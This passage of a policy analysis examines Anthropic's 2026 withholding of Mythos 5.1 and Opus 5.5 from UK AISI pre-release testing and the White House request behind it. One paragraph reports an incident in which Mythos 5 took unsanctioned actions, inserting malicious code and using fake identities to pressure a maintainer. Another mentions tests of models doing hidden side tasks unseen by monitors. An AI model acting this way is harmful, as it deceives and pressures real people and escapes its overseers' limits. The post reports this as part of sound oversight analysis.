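| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes, but testing was unfinished at release | Safeguards against cyberattacks | Anthropic, system card |

AISI therefore had access to at least five Anthropic models before release, counting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one. It probably had some of the unconfirmed ones too, since Anthropic described its work with AISI in September 2025 as an ongoing partnership. When AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Claude 3 was an earlier exception, but the article's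 description suggests that early access had become normal by then.

On the weak reading, Anthropic clearly kept its promise in this period. It gave AISI early and priority access, and that access deepened over time. On the strong reading, its record is much better than in March 2024, but a firm verdict would depend on the releases for which early access is unconfirmed.

Neither of the other two companies that Sunak named was obviously more reliable than Anthropic. Google DeepMind started earlier, giving AISI access to Gemini Ultra before release, according to three people who spoke to TIME. But in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving AISI access first. OpenAI seems to have started later than Anthropic, since Hersey did not count it among the companies that had shared models by June 2024. AISI later tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and it tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before the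 dispute over Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Did any agreement require this access?

On 13 February 2025, Dario Amodei and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It is mostly about using AI to improve public services, with further sections on science, supply chains and start-ups. One sentence concerns AISI, in which Anthropic and the science department agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding" and contains nothing about access to models, so Anthropic could have stopped sharing unreleased models without breaching any specific term.

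The memorandum may have weakened the government's position slightly. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the government signed it while changing its approach to AI safety. Ministers now wanted Anthropic's help with public services and economic growth as well as access to its models for testing, which gave them another reason not to fall out with the company.

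Anthropic and AISI may have a more specific agreement that they have not published. In September 2025 Anthropic referred to its "respective agreements" with CAISI and AISI, and the joint technical report from 2024 mentions the institutes' agreements with leading companies. The February memorandum is consistent with this, because it does not affect any binding agreements. But in the same September post Anthropic called its work with the two institutes voluntary, and AISI used the same word. If Anthropic was obliged to give AISI access, both descriptions were very misleading.

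The US government obtained clearer terms. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum with Anthropic, announced in August 2024, that set up a framework for the US institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. This is close to the strong reading of what Anthropic had promised Sunak, although a framework for access is weaker than a legal duty to provide it. The US institute planned to work closely with AISI when giving Anthropic feedback, so the UK stood to benefit too. But TIME pointed out in January 2025 that the US institute might be better placed to take the lead if it sought access only for itself. AISI had no published agreement of its own to rely on if that happened.

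## The September 2026 models that UK testers did not see first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after Mythos 5 and Fable 5. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 first, though it had given comparable US organisations access. The Financial Times report is better supported than Politico's 2024 article about Claude 3. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. Nobody at Anthropic appears to have disputed the report. People have argued about why Anthropic did this and whether it had a good excuse.

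### What AISI missed

AISI had good reason to want early access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. In a test of turning known Firefox crashes into working attacks, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. It was also the first model to do better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities, such as completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing.

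Other outsiders did test the new model before release. METR, an American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, had access for ten business days to judge how far the model could automate AI research. Three other organisations tried to break Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks, and one, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on it. But the card's four tests of cyber capability all involve finding or exploiting flaws in individual pieces of software. None has the model attack a whole simulated network, as AISI had Mythos 5 do, so AISI's absence probably left a gap in the testing.

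The UK had a stake in early testing even though Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations in the US. Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, went on general release the same day, so anyone who got past its extra safeguards would have had much of what Mythos could do. AISI had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours in June, and there is no sign that it had a chance to try the same with Fable 5.1 before its release.

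### Was Mythos 5.1 the first?

ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left AISI out, as did Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times went further and called it the first time AISI had missed any major model before launch.

Both claims overlook Claude 3, and the Financial Times's also overlooks Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that Mythos 5.1 is the first major Anthropic model since June 2024 to which AISI is known not to have had early access, though early access to several others is unconfirmed. Leaving out Claude 3 makes Anthropic's earlier record look better than it was, and makes the September decision look like a bigger change than it was.

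### Opus 5.5 and the White House request

Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, was also a major model. According to its system card, it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported there. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) credits outside evaluators "including" Frontier Design and METR with testing the model before release, but does not name AISI alongside them. METR again had ten business days of access (METR 2026).

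Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official justified this by saying that "they're American companies" and that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

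Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, treated Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to give AISI. This is probably right, but the evidence is weaker than for Mythos 5.1. The evidence is the White House request and AISI's absence from the testers Anthropic named at launch. No official seems to have said publicly that AISI did not get early access to Opus 5.5.

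Reports also differ on what the White House asked for. In Politico's version, the companies had to wait until US officials had finished before sharing models with AISI, which could still leave AISI time before release. In October the Telegraph described a request not to share new models with AISI before release at all, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

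### Why Anthropic held the models back

Anthropic has not explained its decision. It declined to comment to Politico and had not replied to ITPro by the time ITPro published. It came closest to an explanation in the launch post for Mythos 5.1, where it wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. This statement does not mention testing, but it shows that the US government had a say in who could have the model. Like AISI, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have Mythos 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

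The White House request is the best-supported reason. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, citing Mythos 5.1 as the example, but nobody has said publicly when the White House first made the request. If the official was right that it applied to every new frontier model, it was already in force on 1 September. This is hard to check because the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

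OpenAI's behaviour complicates this explanation, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, in the same week that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US officials finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI some time, or perhaps the request came later than the official implied. For Opus 5.5, the request is the only reason with any direct evidence, and it is consistent with the timing.

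Earlier export restrictions explain less. In June, the US government temporarily banned exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass their guardrails. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that these restrictions covered the previous models and that AISI was still allowed to test Mythos 5. But the restrictions would have made it much harder for Anthropic to refuse a later White House request. Anthropic had offered the government expanded early access to end the dispute, according to ITPro. By mid-July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

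A third possible reason is an incident at AISI. In late July AISI set several models a hacking challenge, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI accepted part of the blame because it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and because a faulty prompt in some runs made the challenge appear to the agent to be unsolvable within the rules.

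Anthropic then paused some external cyber evaluations, as Ticong reported. The pause would be a good reason not to give AISI a stronger model with its filters off a few weeks later, but it doesn't explain why AISI got no early access at all. AISI could have tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, or studied Mythos 5.1's alignment without connecting it to the internet. OpenAI, whose model took the other two actions, still let AISI test Astra. AISI and Anthropic also kept working on the incident. By late October, AISI (2026) had investigated why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, and Anthropic had done its own analysis. There is no evidence that the pause affected Opus 5.5.

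### Does a request from Washington excuse Anthropic?

On the strong reading of the June 2023 promise, Anthropic owed AISI access to both models before release and needs to justify not providing it. Anthropic has more leeway on the weak reading because the two sides were still cooperating on Mythos 5, but a permanent loss of early access would break the promise even on that reading.

Anthropic's best defence is that it is an American company, as the UK always knew. At Bletchley, governments had recognised that each had a role in testing models developed in its own country. A voluntary promise to a foreign government reasonably carries an unspoken condition that the company's own government does not object. The US government had also just shown that it could cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. If Anthropic had defied the White House over a loosely worded promise, it might have lost the freedom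 to share anything with AISI afterwards. The US also had a legitimate interest in going first, because if a new model can find flaws in government systems, officials will want to fix them before anyone abroad has the model, even an ally.

The best argument on the other side is that Anthropic still chose its launch dates. If US officials only wanted to go first, Anthropic could have let them finish, given AISI a week or two and then released the models. The delay would have cost it some sales, but a promise isn't worth much if a company keeps it only when it loses no money by doing so. The White House also made a request rather than giving an order. Nobody has pointed to a rule that barred Anthropic from sharing Mythos 5.1 with AISI, and OpenAI did share Astra. If a White House request is enough to release a company from its promise, the UK could rely on that promise only while the White House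 had no objection.

How good Anthropic's excuse is therefore depends on which account of the request is correct. It is fairly good if the White House objected to any sharing before release, since waiting would not have helped, but weak if the White House only wanted the first look. Neither account explains why Anthropic stayed silent. It could have announced that it wanted to give AISI the models and that the US government had asked it not to. This might have annoyed the administration, but a senior official described the request to Politico that same month.

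### Should testing be mandatory?

The Cabinet Office played the matter down in public, telling ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and citing the test of Astra. But the Financial Times reported that officials privately feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, so the public statement is weak evidence that the government was content.

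Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its US counterpart. His concern doesn't depend on what Anthropic promised in 2023. If US reviews replace UK tests, the institute with less capacity will check the most dangerous models.

Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thought the UK should have expected this. He called the Financial Times report "just the start of what is to come" and said that any UK strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a UK-led network of institutes that needs early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

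Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The Ada Lovelace Institute had argued much the same in 2024, but the September 2026 models were a better example, because the UK still had no legal power to demand access to them nearly three years after Donelan defended the lack of an AI bill.

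A law making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would have covered Fable 5.1 and probably Opus 5.5, but it could not easily have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If the US government forbade a company to comply, the company might keep its model out of Britain, leaving British users without it.

Still, a legal requirement would change the bargaining. In September 2026, Anthropic faced almost no consequences in Britain for going along with the White House. If doing so had meant losing or delaying British sales, it would have had a reason to push back, and US officials might have had a reason to listen. McBride's point limits how much this could achieve, since no testing law would make Britain less dependent on American models.

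### The access the UK regained

The White House reversed its position less than three weeks after Politico's report. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October and said that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for it (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The next day, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the UK would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

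His caution was justified, because the UK had regained only Washington's permission. American developers could share models with AISI again without angering the administration, but they did not have to. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and neither seems to have made a new public commitment. The episode supports McBride's view that Washington decides what AISI sees, although the quick reversal suggests the UK had more influence than he allowed for.

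In September, The Next Web had proposed judging whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception by whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before release. AISI does not seem to have received Opus 5.5 in time, but that was before the reversal. It probably did have Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, before release. The Mythos 5.2 system card has a section on UK AISI testing, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists among the alignment findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic normally publishes a system card when it releases a model, so AISI had very probably tested Mythos 5.2 by then. This is good evidence that access resumed, but not that it was as early or as deep as before September.
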